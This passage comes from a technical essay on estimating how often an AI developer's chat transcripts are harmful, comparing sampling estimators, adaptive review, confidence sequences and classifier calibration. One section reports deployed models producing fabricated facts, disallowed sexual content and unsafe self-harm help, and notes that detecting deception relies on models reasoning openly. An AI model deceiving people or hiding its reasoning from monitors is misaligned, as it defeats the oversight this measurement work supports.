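| Medical reviews, 2019 | 2.15% | 100% (65%) | 87.8% (48%) | 79.1% (40%) |
| Bush emails | 0.35% | 100% (78%) | 95.3% (77%) | 88.5% (75%) |
| Enron emails | 0.15% | 99.6% (83%) | 80.3% (81%) | 68.4% (79%) |

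The method stopped close to its target on the medical reviews. On the Enron emails, where the items being sought are closest in rarity to harmful transcripts, it did no better than reading at random when the target was 90% or 80%.

Part of the reason is that the method needed about 20 gigabytes of memory for a topic with 15,000 documents, so Li and Kanoulas split the email collections into groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model for each. An average Enron group held only one or two relevant documents, too few to learn from. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* that memory use grows with the square of the collection's size. At that rate, a million transcripts would take about 90 terabytes.

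The formulas don't require this much memory. Each π_ij depends only on the draw probabilities of i and j, and the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate needs it only for pairs of relevant documents.

Random draws also slow down the search. On the 2017 medical reviews, after 40% of the collection had been read, the standard method had found every relevant document and Li and Kanoulas's method had found 85% of them, though theirs also estimated the total, with an error of about 10%. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, call such methods "interventional" because they change the review itself to support an estimate. They point out that a review manager can't use such a method if the review software doesn't allow changes to how it selects documents.

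### The flaw in the proof

Li and Kanoulas try to prove that both of their estimators are unbiased. Their proofs treat each round's draws as independent of earlier rounds, but the draw probabilities depend on those rounds because the model is retrained on their labels.

This breaks the proof for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The proof replaces the average of "reviewers read document i" with π_i, which is valid only if π_i is the true inclusion probability, a fixed number, but their formula gives a number that changes from one path to another.

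The effect appears even with a single harmful transcript and two draws with replacement. The transcript has a 0.1 chance of being drawn first. If it is, its chance on the second draw rises to 0.5. Otherwise, its chance stays at 0.1. Its contribution to the estimated total should average 1.

| Path | Chance of path | π_i by the formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | 0.10 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 1.82 |
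| Drawn only second | 0.09 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 | 5.26 |
| Never drawn | 0.81 | | 0 |

The average contribution is 0.10 × 1.82 + 0.09 × 5.26, or about 0.66. The estimate therefore misses a third of the harm on average.

The true inclusion probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Once the software has drawn the transcript, the second draw can't affect whether it is in the sample, so the 0.5 is irrelevant. Dividing by 0.19 on both paths that include the transcript gives an average contribution of 0.19/0.19 = 1. But this works only because the example specifies what would have happened on every path.

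Dividing the label by the draw probability and averaging over the two draws also gives 1 on average, without using the inclusion probability. The first draw contributes 1/0.1 with probability 0.1, which averages 1. The second contributes 1/0.5 with probability 0.5 if the software drew the transcript first, and 1/0.1 with probability 0.1 if it didn't. Both cases average 1, so the mean of the two draws also averages 1.

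In a real review, the Horvitz-Thompson error would usually make the estimated harm rate too low. Once a model has trained on a transcript labelled harmful, it will tend to rank that transcript near the top. The formula then overstates the transcript's inclusion probability and gives it too little weight. Suppose the software in the invented month made 2,000 draws by Li and Kanoulas's rule and retrained after each one. If a harmful transcript moved from the middle of the ranking to near the top once labelled, its average contribution would be about a sixth of what it should be.

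Li and Kanoulas found that their estimates were too low on the 2017 medical reviews with targets of 90% and 80%, but accurate with a target of 100%. They attribute this to the scarcity of relevant documents. The faulty weights would produce the same pattern, because the error shrinks as reviewers read more and every inclusion probability approaches 1. Stopping as soon as the estimate reaches its target would also favour low estimates, so we can't tell the three causes apart from results recorded at the stopping point.

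Their comparison of the two estimators on 12 other medical topics offers a hint. When the target was 80% and the rule used only the estimated total, the Horvitz-Thompson version missed the target by 9.5% and the Hansen-Hurwitz version by 3.7%. Horvitz-Thompson did better when the target was 100%, and they recommend Horvitz-Thompson overall.

The proof for the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator also assumes independence, but the assumption is unnecessary because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the draws are independent. The only remaining gap is tiny and comes from the last-ranked document. Its draw probability is proportional to log(N/N), which is zero, so if it is relevant, it goes uncounted in that round.

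### Each step is right given the past

The repair works for any adaptive review in which software makes a random selection at each step. Let q_t(i) be the chance that step t selects transcript i, given everything that has happened so far. If the software draws with replacement, the estimate of the harm rate from step t alone is

Z_t = (1/N) · y_i/q_t(i),

where i is the transcript it selected. Averaged over the possible selections at that step, this is (1/N) · Σ q_t(i) · y_i/q_t(i), which is the true rate. The same is true after any history, so Z_t is also right on average over all histories. The final estimate is the average of Z_1 to Z_n.

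Most teams would rather not draw the same transcript twice. Without replacement, y_i/q_t(i) estimates only the number of harmful transcripts among those still unread, so the analyst has to add the ones already found:

Z_t = (1/N) · [harmful transcripts found before step t + y_i/q_t(i)].

Suppose E and F, the two transcripts from the same user, are both harmful and G and H are not. The first step estimates a total of 4 if the software picks E or F and 0 if it picks G or H, so its average estimate is 2. If the software picks E first, the second-step estimate is 1 + 1/0.8 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise. If it picks G first, the second-step estimate is 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. In both cases the second-step estimate averages 2, the true total, even though the software follows up on E and not on G.

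The software must calculate q_t before anyone sees the next label, and every unread transcript must have some chance of being selected at every step. The formula uses only the probability of the transcript selected at each step, so a review of 2,000 transcripts requires storing only 2,000 numbers. Similar cases that a reviewer finds by searching the log by hand have no selection probability to store, so they can't enter the estimate as if the software had drawn them.

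### A variance without pairs

Step-by-step estimates also avoid joint inclusion probabilities. Let D_t = Z_t − θ be the error at step t, where θ is the true rate. Given the past, D_t has mean zero. Errors with this property are called *martingale differences*.

For two steps s and t, with s earlier, D_s is already a known number when step t begins. The product D_s·D_t therefore averages zero, so the two errors have no covariance. They can still depend on each other, since an early find may change the size of later errors. The variance of the final estimate is then

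V = (1/n²) · Σ Var(Z_t),

with no terms for pairs.

In the two-draw example, the first draw has a variance of 9. The second has a variance of 1 if the software picked the transcript on the first draw and 9 if it didn't, so its average variance is 8.2. The variance of the final estimate is (9 + 8.2)/4 = 4.3. A direct calculation over all four possible outcomes gives the same figure.

If the number of steps is fixed in advance, the ordinary formula for the variance of an average,

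v = Σ (Z_t − average)² / [n(n − 1)],

is exactly unbiased as well, because every Z_t has the same mean and the errors are uncorrelated. In the two-draw example, it also averages 4.3. This is the formula that Li and Kanoulas use for their Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, so their warning about bias is unnecessary there. It is justified for the Horvitz-Thompson version, whose inclusion probabilities are wrong.

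For 95% coverage, the final estimate also has to be roughly normal. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, list conditions under which this holds as the number of reviews grows:

- The average variance of the steps must settle down to the same value on every path. It might not if an early find sends the review in a completely different direction.
- No single step may dominate the total. One harmful transcript with a very low selection probability could break this condition.
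- Each unread transcript's chance must stay above some fixed fraction of what a uniform draw would give it.

They also need a limit on the fourth power of the weighted errors, so that the variance estimate itself settles down.

Retraining in batches fits the same scheme. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes an audit that buys labels for online comments in waves and treats each wave's error as a martingale difference. Within each wave, the audit uses systematic sampling, which has no unbiased variance estimator, so the audit approximates the variance with the Poisson sampling formula.

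A developer who retrains every night could simplify this further by reviewing each day's transcripts separately. Given the past, Tuesday's selection probabilities are fixed before Tuesday's review begins, so any of the earlier methods gives an unbiased estimate of Tuesday's harmful transcripts. The daily errors are uncorrelated, so the analyst can add the daily totals and their variances to get the month's total and variance. However, the team can't go back to an earlier day's transcripts for measurement after learning something new.

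### Pro-Active Inference

Wu and colleagues developed their method as a successor to Zrnic and Candès's approach. Zrnic and Candès's sequential version goes through the data in a fixed order and decides whether to label each item or skip it for good. Pro-Active Inference can choose any unlabelled item at every step. It also uses a model's predictions, as the difference estimator does:

Z_t = (1/N) · [labels found so far + predictions for the rest + (y_i − f_i)/q_t(i)].

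The model can retrain after every label without biasing the estimate.

The tests of the method used eight datasets, with budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the data. Each selection probability gave equal weight to a uniform rule and the model's uncertainty. On seven of the datasets, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

The exception was credit card fraud, the dataset most like a harm rate. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, or about 0.16%. With the smallest budget, about 3,560 labels, coverage fell to 64.6%, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the software rarely selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample contained none of these, both the estimate and its standard error were too low. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) proposes a similar estimator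 and proves it is unbiased for any finite sample if every remaining item has some chance of being selected at each step. When Wu and colleagues tested it on the fraud data, its coverage was 63.4%. Unbiasedness therefore did little to prevent low coverage at this sample size, and the invented month has a lower rate and fewer reviews.

It's also unclear how much adaptive selection narrows the interval. Pro-Active Inference was more precise than uniform sampling on five of the other seven datasets and less precise on the other two, regardless of the budget. On datasets of malware, possible HIV drugs and survey answers about online scams, the model's first update tended to make its predictions worse, and freezing the model at the start made the estimates considerably more precise. On the three datasets where the first update tended to help, freezing the model made the estimates less precise.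 *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) found that uniform selection gave intervals about as narrow as a mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based selection, and sometimes slightly narrower.

A developer may still want adaptive selection because it finds more harm. The step-by-step estimator can measure the harm rate during such a review, but selecting transcripts by a fixed risk score might measure it just as precisely.

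### Learning where the rare cases are

The case for adapting is strongest when nobody knows in advance where the rare cases lie. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) study classifier evaluation when positive items may be as rare as one in a million, and show why random sampling fails for measures such as recall, the share of positives that the classifier catches. If positives make up a fraction ε of the data and recall is G, an estimate from n random labels has a variance of about G(1 − G)/(nε). In the invented month, the flag catches 500 of 698 harmful transcripts, a recall of 72%. Estimating this recall with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 117,000 random labels.

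Marchant and Rubinstein's alternative is *adaptive importance sampling*. The software draws a small batch with replacement and weights each item by its natural frequency divided by its draw probability. It then updates a model of which items are likely to be positive and uses it to choose new draw probabilities. The final estimate averages the weighted results from every batch. This is the same step-by-step estimator, and they use a martingale argument to prove that it converges to the true value and becomes approximately normal. They recommend small batches because frequent updates tend to improve precision. Their method matched or beat four alternatives in six of seven tests.

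Adaptive importance sampling needs positive labels to learn from, and a harm review may not supply enough of the right kind. In the invented month, even with the best fixed weighting, reviewers find about 14 harmful transcripts on average, and only about 0.3 of those are unflagged. The software would learn more about the harm that the classifier already catches and almost nothing about the missed harm that causes most of the uncertainty. Pooling labels over many months would help more than updating quickly within one month.

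### Intervals that allow constant checking

An adaptive team will probably check the harm rate every day and may stop when the interval seems narrow enough. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't designed for this. Each one has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the chance that at least one misses grows with every check.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The team can therefore check the interval as often as it likes and stop for any reason. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents one for auditors who want to know how much of a company's reported money is misstated. That sequence allows the selection probabilities to change at each step in response to earlier findings.

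Their construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate rate m, a gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that m is wrong. After each label, the fortune W changes to

W_t = W_{t−1} · [1 + λ_t(Z_t − m)],

where λ_t is a stake chosen before the label arrives and small enough that the fortune can't go negative. If m is the true rate, Z_t − m averages zero, so the game is fair and the expected fortune stays at 1. A result called Ville's inequality says that a fortune in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore reject any candidate m whose gambler reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the 95% interval. A common variant uses two gamblers for each candidate, one betting that the true rate is higher and one that it is lower, and rejects m when either reaches 40.

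The guarantee holds for any number of labels and doesn't need a normal approximation, so it avoids the failure in the fraud data, but its intervals are usually wider. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) compared methods for estimating the share of wrong labels in four datasets to within 2 percentage points, with 95.5% confidence. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, their confidence sequence needed a median of 603 checks when sampling favoured groups of records with uncertain labels, and 814 when sampling was random. An ordinary interval for a random sample needed 1,481 but, unlike theirs, didn't use predictions. On two of the other datasets, the confidence sequence needed about twice as many checks as the ordinary interval.

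One of Shekhar and colleagues' versions had usually not reached the goal after 5,000 checks on the Kenyan data. It selected records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong. Lin and colleagues instead select in proportion to the standard deviation of the predicted error, which is close to the square root of that chance when errors are rare. Selecting in proportion to the square root also works best for fixed risk scores.

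Lin and colleagues also tried an interval based on a statistical model, which needed fewer checks, with a median of 250 to estimate a measure of species diversity. When the review stopped, the interval contained the true value in 96 of 100 runs, but it contained the true value at every check in only 71 of the 100. The interval was therefore adequate for a single report at the end, but a team that acted on it throughout the review would have been misled at some point in 29 runs.

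A margin of 2 percentage points is almost 30 times the harm rate in the invented month, and a confidence sequence has trouble producing a much smaller one. If half of each selection probability comes from a uniform rule, a harmful transcript that the other half almost never selects could produce a Z_t of about 2, which is a single-step estimate of 200% for the harm rate. The gambler betting that the true rate is lower than m must keep the stake small enough not to lose everything on such a transcript, so each harmless transcript multiplies the fortune by only about 1 + m/2. Even if all 2,000 reviewed transcripts were harmless, the upper limit would be about 0.37%, more than five times the true rate.

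## The separate-sample view: keep measurement apart from prioritised review

All the methods so far estimate the harm rate from the prioritised review itself, so software has to choose the transcripts at random and record how likely each choice was. On the separate-sample view, this requirement is too restrictive. Reviewers should look for harm however they like, and the developer should measure the rate from an independent random sample.

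Much of the appeal of a separate sample is practical. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that lawyers searching for relevant documents often supplement a model's ranking with keyword searches, documents from related projects and their own knowledge of the case. A safety team that follows up complaints and hunches works in a similar way, and nobody can say how likely a hunch was to lead to a particular transcript.

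This kind of review can't use an interventional method such as Li and Kanoulas's. Lewis and colleagues contrast interventional methods with *standoff* stopping rules, which let reviewers read documents in any order and for any reason but usually need a separate random sample. *Hybrid* rules control only part of the review.

A uniform sample also works equally well for every kind of harm. In the invented month, giving flagged transcripts 100 times the weight of unflagged ones makes 2,000 draws about as informative as 3,457 uniform draws for the harm the classifier detects, but only about as informative as 1,015 for harm unrelated to the flags. Pinterest draws a separate sample for each policy, but a developer who tracks twenty kinds of harm with human reviewers probably can't have them review twenty samples.

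### Stopping at the target

Even a random sample gives a biased estimate if the team also uses it carelessly to decide when to stop. In a common procedure, a legal team labels each document in a random sample as relevant or not before the review. During the review, the team counts how many of the relevant ones the reviewers have reached. If they have reached 40 out of 50, the estimated recall (the share of all relevant documents found) is 80%. The team stops as soon as the estimate meets its target.

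Lewis and colleagues prove that this stops too early on average. Their example is a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50%. If the sample has two documents, the review stops when it reaches either one. Two random places in the reading order divide it into three parts of equal average length, so the review stops about a third of the way through, with a third of the relevant documents found. For a sample of n documents from N, where n is even, the average recall at the stopping point is

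(1/2) × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N.

For a sample of 10 from a large collection, this is about 45%. It stays below 50% unless the sample includes the whole collection.

The bias arises because the team checks the estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it is high enough, which tends to happen when chance has pushed it up. Estimates of harm rates have the same problem. Suppose a reviewer in the invented month reads random transcripts until one is harmful, then divides 1 by the number read. The result averages about 0.51%, seven times the true rate.

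Some teams instead sample the unread documents near the end of the review. They stop if the sample contains nothing relevant, and otherwise use it to retrain the model and continue. Suppose 1% of unread transcripts are harmful and the team reads 200 of them in each sample. A single sample has a 13% chance of containing no harmful transcripts. If the team samples five times and the harm rate among unread transcripts barely changes, the chance that at least one sample contains none is 51%.

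Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by fixing in advance how many of the sample's relevant documents reviewers must find. Suppose the sample contains 14 relevant documents, and the review continues until reviewers have found them all. While recall is still below 80%, the chance that they have already found all 14 is less than 0.8^14, or 4.4%. So when the review stops, the team can be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. Finding 28 of 30 relevant documents in the sample is also enough, as is finding 111 of 129.

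A larger random sample can reduce the total amount of reviewing, because the prioritised review then overshoots its target by less. For one test topic, Lewis and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with each sample size. The longest run with 14 relevant documents in the sample took 14 times as much reviewing as the longest run with 30.

The bound on recall also gives an interval for the harm rate. If reviewers have found 560 harmful transcripts and recall is at least 80%, the log contains between 560 and 700 harmful transcripts. But this approach requires far more reading than reviewers can do in the invented month. A random sample would need about 20,000 transcripts to include 14 harmful ones. If the risk score didn't help to rank the unflagged transcripts, reviewers would have to read nearly 300,000 of them, plus all 10,000 flagged ones, to reach 80% recall.

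### OpenAI's uniform samples

Williams and colleagues took uniform samples of ChatGPT traffic to measure how often four GPT-5-series models misbehaved after release. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Roughly 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment in March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, the rates per 100,000 replies were 322.3 for fabricated facts, 110.2 for disallowed sexual content and 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm. In a sample of 700,000, the self-harm rate would mean about 26 replies, with a 95% sampling interval of roughly 2.3 to 5.1 per 100,000.

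Grading errors could easily matter more than sampling error. One false positive in every 100,000 harmless replies would account for over a quarter of the self-harm rate. Williams and colleagues say their graders passed validation but may be imperfect, and that the rates measure what a fixed grading procedure finds. Detecting deception often depends on whether the model's written reasoning reveals its intent, and they warn that future models may reason less openly.

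Changing the grader is a partial check. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's own models. When they used a different OpenAI model as the judge, the order changed for only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. This suggests the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the two judges they used, but the comparison can't reveal a bias that both share. The rates could also be wrong even if the ranking is stable.

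Williams and colleagues also left out OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People who opt out may use ChatGPT differently. If half of all traffic were excluded and had twice the harm rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 50% higher than the rate in the included traffic, and a larger sample wouldn't remove that difference.

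Very rare behaviour is still a problem for a uniform sample. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case if the true rate is about 3 per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for the company's forecasts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias. That correction would bring back the weighting that a uniform sample avoids.

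In the invented month, a grader that could label 700,000 transcripts could probably label all 1,000,000. The grader's rate would then have no sampling error, but the developer would still need to know how often the grader was wrong. People would have to estimate that from a much smaller sample, with the label-error corrections that Pinterest uses.

### Calibrating a classifier and extrapolating

A developer can also estimate the rate in new traffic without labelling any of it. Wu and Resnick (2024) describe a two-phase method in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from one dataset, and the analyst estimates the chance of harm at each risk score. The sample can favour high scores as long as selection is random among items with similar scores. In the extrapolation phase, the classifier scores a new dataset, and the analyst uses the earlier relationship between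 scores and labels to estimate its harm rate.

The analyst has to assume that part of this relationship stays the same. If the *calibration curve* is stable, a transcript with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. If the *class-conditional densities* are stable, the spread of scores within each class, harmful and harmless, is the same as before.

Suppose the developer knows the invented month's figures exactly. In that month, 5% of flagged transcripts and 0.02% of unflagged ones are harmful. The classifier flags 71.6% of harmful transcripts and 0.95% of harmless ones. The next month also has 1,000,000 transcripts, but the number of flags may change. The table shows the estimated harm rate under each assumption.

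| Flags next month | Stable calibration curve | Stable class-conditional densities |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.065% | Below zero |
| 10,000 | 0.070% | 0.070% |
| 20,000 | 0.120% | 1.48% |

If the curve is stable, 5% of the additional flagged transcripts are harmful. If the densities are stable, harmless transcripts can produce only about 10,000 flags, so the rest must come from a surge in harmful transcripts. Wu and Resnick note that assuming a stable curve dampens changes, while assuming stable densities amplifies them and can push an estimate to 0% or 100%.

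Whether to assume stable densities or a stable curve depends on what causes the label. A disease causes its symptoms, so patients who have it may produce similar test scores from one year to the next, which favours stable densities. Readers judge a comment to be toxic because of its words, which favours a stable curve, and harm labels probably work the same way. But the curve can still shift, because different kinds of transcript can have the same score. If chemistry homework and disguised questions about weapons both score 0.3, the chance of harm at that score rises when the disguised questions become more common.

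Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when the analyst makes the wrong assumption. With a weak classifier, one estimate was 24% when the true rate was 60%, and its 95% interval ran only from 23% to 26%. Another was 98% when the true rate was 33%. With a strong classifier, the same two errors were about 7 and 3 percentage points.

They then estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube throughout 2022, using about 1,150 labels per platform from August 2021. The choice of assumption affected the results much more than sampling error did. Late in the year, whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic depended on which assumption they used. As a partial check, they suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier, because an assumption is more plausible if both classifiers give similar answers.

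A developer's model also changes. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. They say that updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate this comparison. Such updates could also change what a risk score means, and the developer would need fresh labels to find out.

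### Basu's elephant

Statisticians who favour models have a famous argument against weighting by selection probability. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) imagined a circus owner who needs the total weight of his 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo had the herd's average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, so they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900.

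They select Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. The statistician loses his job over the estimator, which would have given 4,900 times Jumbo's weight if they had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant.

If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo weighs 6 and the whole herd weighs 200, the estimate of the herd's weight is 4.04 tonnes when Sambo is sampled and 29,400 tonnes when Jumbo is. The estimator is right on average, but *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that it is far from the truth in every possible sample.

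A harm review can come close to this. With 1,000 reviews for each group in the invented month, reviewers find no harmful unflagged transcripts 82% of the time, and the estimated total is then around 500. Each harmful unflagged transcript they find adds 990 to the estimate. The true total, 698, falls between the values the estimate usually takes.

Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount a reply by Jaroslav Hájek, who also devised the variance approximation described earlier. He recommended a ratio estimator for cases like this, which uses a related quantity a_i that is known for every unit. For the elephants, a_i would be the old weight:

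estimated total = (total of all a_i) × (Σ y_i/π_i)/(Σ a_i/π_i).

When the sample is a single elephant, the selection probabilities cancel. Suppose the herd weighed 195 tonnes three years ago and every elephant has since gained 0.1 tonnes. Weighing Sambo now gives an estimate of 200 tonnes for the herd, and weighing Jumbo gives about 198.

The difference estimator, which starts from the old total and adds the weighted gain, solves only part of the problem. It gives 195.1 tonnes if they weigh Sambo but 685 tonnes if they weigh Jumbo, because it still multiplies Jumbo's gain by 4,900.

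Both replies depend on the old weights being good predictions of the new ones. Nobody has a prediction that good for the harm a classifier misses. In the invented month, with 1,000 reviews for each group and a_i set to each group's predicted harm rate, the ratio estimator gives exactly the same answer as Horvitz-Thompson.

Ignoring the selection probabilities can be worse. In Datta and Polson's simulations, a simple Bayesian estimator, close to the plain average of the observed values, had the smallest error when the chance of observing a unit did not depend on its outcome. When they made units with higher outcomes more likely to be observed, the estimates were too high. In a review that finds 50 harmful transcripts among 2,000, half of them flagged, this estimator would give a harm rate of about 2.5%, over 35 times the true rate.

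Basu's design is also especially poor because Sambo's high chance of selection is unrelated to his share of the herd's weight. Milder weighting makes the estimate jump less in a harm review. If flagged transcripts have 16 times the selection weight of unflagged ones, the best ratio for the invented month, each harmful unflagged transcript in a sample of 2,000 adds 575 to the estimated total, compared with 500 in a uniform sample.

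### Combining a random sample with the review

Uniform sampling therefore doesn't remove the difficulty. In the invented month, a uniform sample of 2,000 contains about 1.4 harmful transcripts on average, and none a quarter of the time. The estimated harm rate can only be a multiple of 0.05%. A team that used its whole budget for a uniform sample would also catch very few harmful transcripts.

Splitting the budget lets the team do both prioritised review and measurement. The table compares several ways to use 2,000 reviews. In the last four rows, reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged transcripts as the prioritised review and use the other 1,000 reviews for measurement.

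| Measurement | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 reviews on a uniform sample | 1.4 | 0.059 |
| Uniform sample, used alone | 51 | 0.083 |
| Uniform sample of everything unread, plus a count of known harm | 51 | 0.080 |
| 200 unread flagged and 800 unflagged transcripts, plus a count of known harm | 60 | 0.051 |
| Uniform sample, pooled with the prioritised review | 51 | 0.045 |

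Using the uniform sample alone keeps measurement completely separate from prioritised review, but it discards what reviewers found in that review. Adding the two sets of results would count some harm twice, because the uniform sample also represents the transcripts that the prioritised review covered.

One way to avoid this is to finish the prioritised review first. If reviewers have read M transcripts and found H harmful ones, the team then draws n transcripts at random from the N − M that nobody has read. If x of those are harmful, the estimated total is

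H + (N − M) × x/n.

The harm already found is counted once and adds no sampling error. The second part estimates the harm in the rest of the log, and it is right on average whatever the reviewers read earlier. The first review can therefore follow a strict priority order, adapt as it goes or rely on hunches, and the team doesn't need selection probabilities for it.

This gains little in the invented month if the second sample is uniform, because 450 of the 500 harmful flagged transcripts are still unread. It is much better to sample the unread flagged and unread unflagged transcripts separately, estimate the harm in each group, and add both estimates to H. With 200 reviews in the flagged group and 800 in the unflagged group, the standard error falls to 0.051 percentage points, and the team still doesn't need to know how the first 1,000 transcripts were chosen.

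If the prioritised review was random, the team can pool the two samples. A flagged transcript has a 10% chance of selection for the prioritised review and a 0.1% chance of selection for an independent uniform sample of the whole log. Its combined probability of being in at least one sample is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or 10.09%. For an unflagged transcript, the combined probability is 0.1%. The analyst counts each harmful transcript once and divides by its combined probability. The estimate and its standard error are almost the same as those from the earlier design with weights of 100 and 1.

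When the team draws the uniform random sample before the prioritised review is complete, it has to control what reviewers learn from the sample. If they add every harmful transcript in the sample to the prioritised review, and the analyst uses only the rest of the sample to estimate harm among unread transcripts, the estimate will always be zero because no harmful transcripts remain in the sample. Lewis and colleagues assume that different people read the random sample and the main review, and they include the cost of reading a document twice when it appears in both. A developer may need to act at once on a dangerous transcript in the random sample, but the analyst should still treat it as part of that sample. If the transcript leads reviewers to similar cases, those cases shouldn't enter the known count H unless the team draws a new random sample afterwards.

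## Whether every transcript has a known and positive chance of review

All five views rely on random selection with known chances, but at different points in the review. The survey-sampling, approximation and randomised-priority views require every transcript to have a known, positive chance of selection before the review starts. The sequential view requires this at each step. Under the separate-sample view, reviewers can read whatever they like, and the requirement applies to a second sample. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) lists a positive chance of selection for every unit as its first assumption, which many review queues don't satisfy.

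### When unflagged transcripts have no chance

If reviewers in the invented month read only 2,000 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, the inclusion probability is 0.2 for flagged transcripts and zero for the rest. Over repeated selections, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate then averages 500 harmful transcripts instead of 698. It misses the other 198, or 28% of the harmful transcripts, because they are unflagged and can never be selected.

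The standard error is about 44 transcripts, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.041% to 0.059% and misses the true rate of 0.0698%. Reading more flagged transcripts makes this worse because the interval narrows around 0.05%. A variance formula measures how much the estimate varies between reruns, so it doesn't account for harm that every rerun misses. If reviewers read the 2,000 highest-scoring transcripts instead, the selection never changes, so the estimated variance is zero.

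A better estimator wouldn't help. Two logs could have identical flagged transcripts, but one could have 198 harmful unflagged transcripts and the other 50,000. Strict review would produce the same data from both, so no estimate from that data could be right on average for both. Aronow and Samii state the general rule that totals can't be estimated without bias unless every unit has a positive chance of being selected.

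Strict review also makes the estimate depend on the flagging threshold. If the developer raises the threshold, fewer harmful transcripts are flagged even though the model behaves as before. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by letting scores affect only a transcript's chance of selection.

### What outside assumptions can add

Even if reviewers read all 10,000 flagged transcripts and found all 500 harmful ones among them, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0.05%, if no unflagged transcript is harmful, to 99.05%, if they all are. Narrowing this range requires information or assumptions from outside the review. The table shows how much some assumptions would narrow it.

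| Assumption | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 99.05% |
| Unflagged transcripts are harmful no more often than flagged ones | 0.05% | 5% |
| The flag catches between 60% and 80% of harm | 0.063% | 0.083% |
| The harm rate among unflagged transcripts is between half and twice an earlier figure of 0.02% | 0.060% | 0.090% |

The range in the second row requires only a classifier that works better than chance, but its upper limit is about 70 times the true rate. The ranges in the last two rows are useful, but both require someone to have labelled unflagged transcripts.

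The flag's recall, the share of harmful transcripts it catches, is easy to misestimate. Suppose the developer estimates it from earlier reviews that each read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts. On average, each review finds 50 harmful flagged transcripts and 0.2 harmful unflagged ones. Simple counting gives a recall of 99.6%, which would imply only about 502 harmful transcripts in the log. Weighting each harmful transcript found by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the correct recall, 71.6%. Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, treated 116,761 respondents to a US drug survey as a whole population and repeatedly drew samples that over-represented older people. Weighted estimates of a classifier's recall could come closer to its full-population recall than unweighted ones.

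The last row resembles the method in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026), which calibrates and extrapolates a separate harm rate for each range of risk scores. The method relies on a stable calibration curve, and strict review can't test whether the curve is stable for unflagged transcripts.

A small random sample of unflagged transcripts can replace these assumptions. If reviewers read 300 of them and found no harm, the developer could say with 95% confidence that under 1% of unflagged transcripts are harmful. That would lower the upper limit for the whole log from 99.05% to about 1%.

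### How a review loses its probabilities

Reviewers can know each transcript's chance of review at the start and lose track of it later. Whether they can recover it from a good log depends on what went wrong.

If the developer rescores transcripts midway, the analyst can recover each transcript's original chance of review only if the log stored it at selection. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes this fault in systems that pick web content partly at random and learn from users' clicks. Some of these systems stored references to a database that another process kept updating, so the values the analyst saw later weren't the ones used to make the choice.

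Calculating a transcript's chance of review from a score updated afterward could hide almost all the harmful transcripts the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers find a harmful unflagged transcript, which had about a 0.1% chance of review, and the classifier then retrains on that label and flags the transcript. An analyst who uses the new score will assume a 10% chance and count the transcript as 10 instead of 990. If this happened every time, the 198 harmful unflagged transcripts would add only 2 to the estimated total on average.

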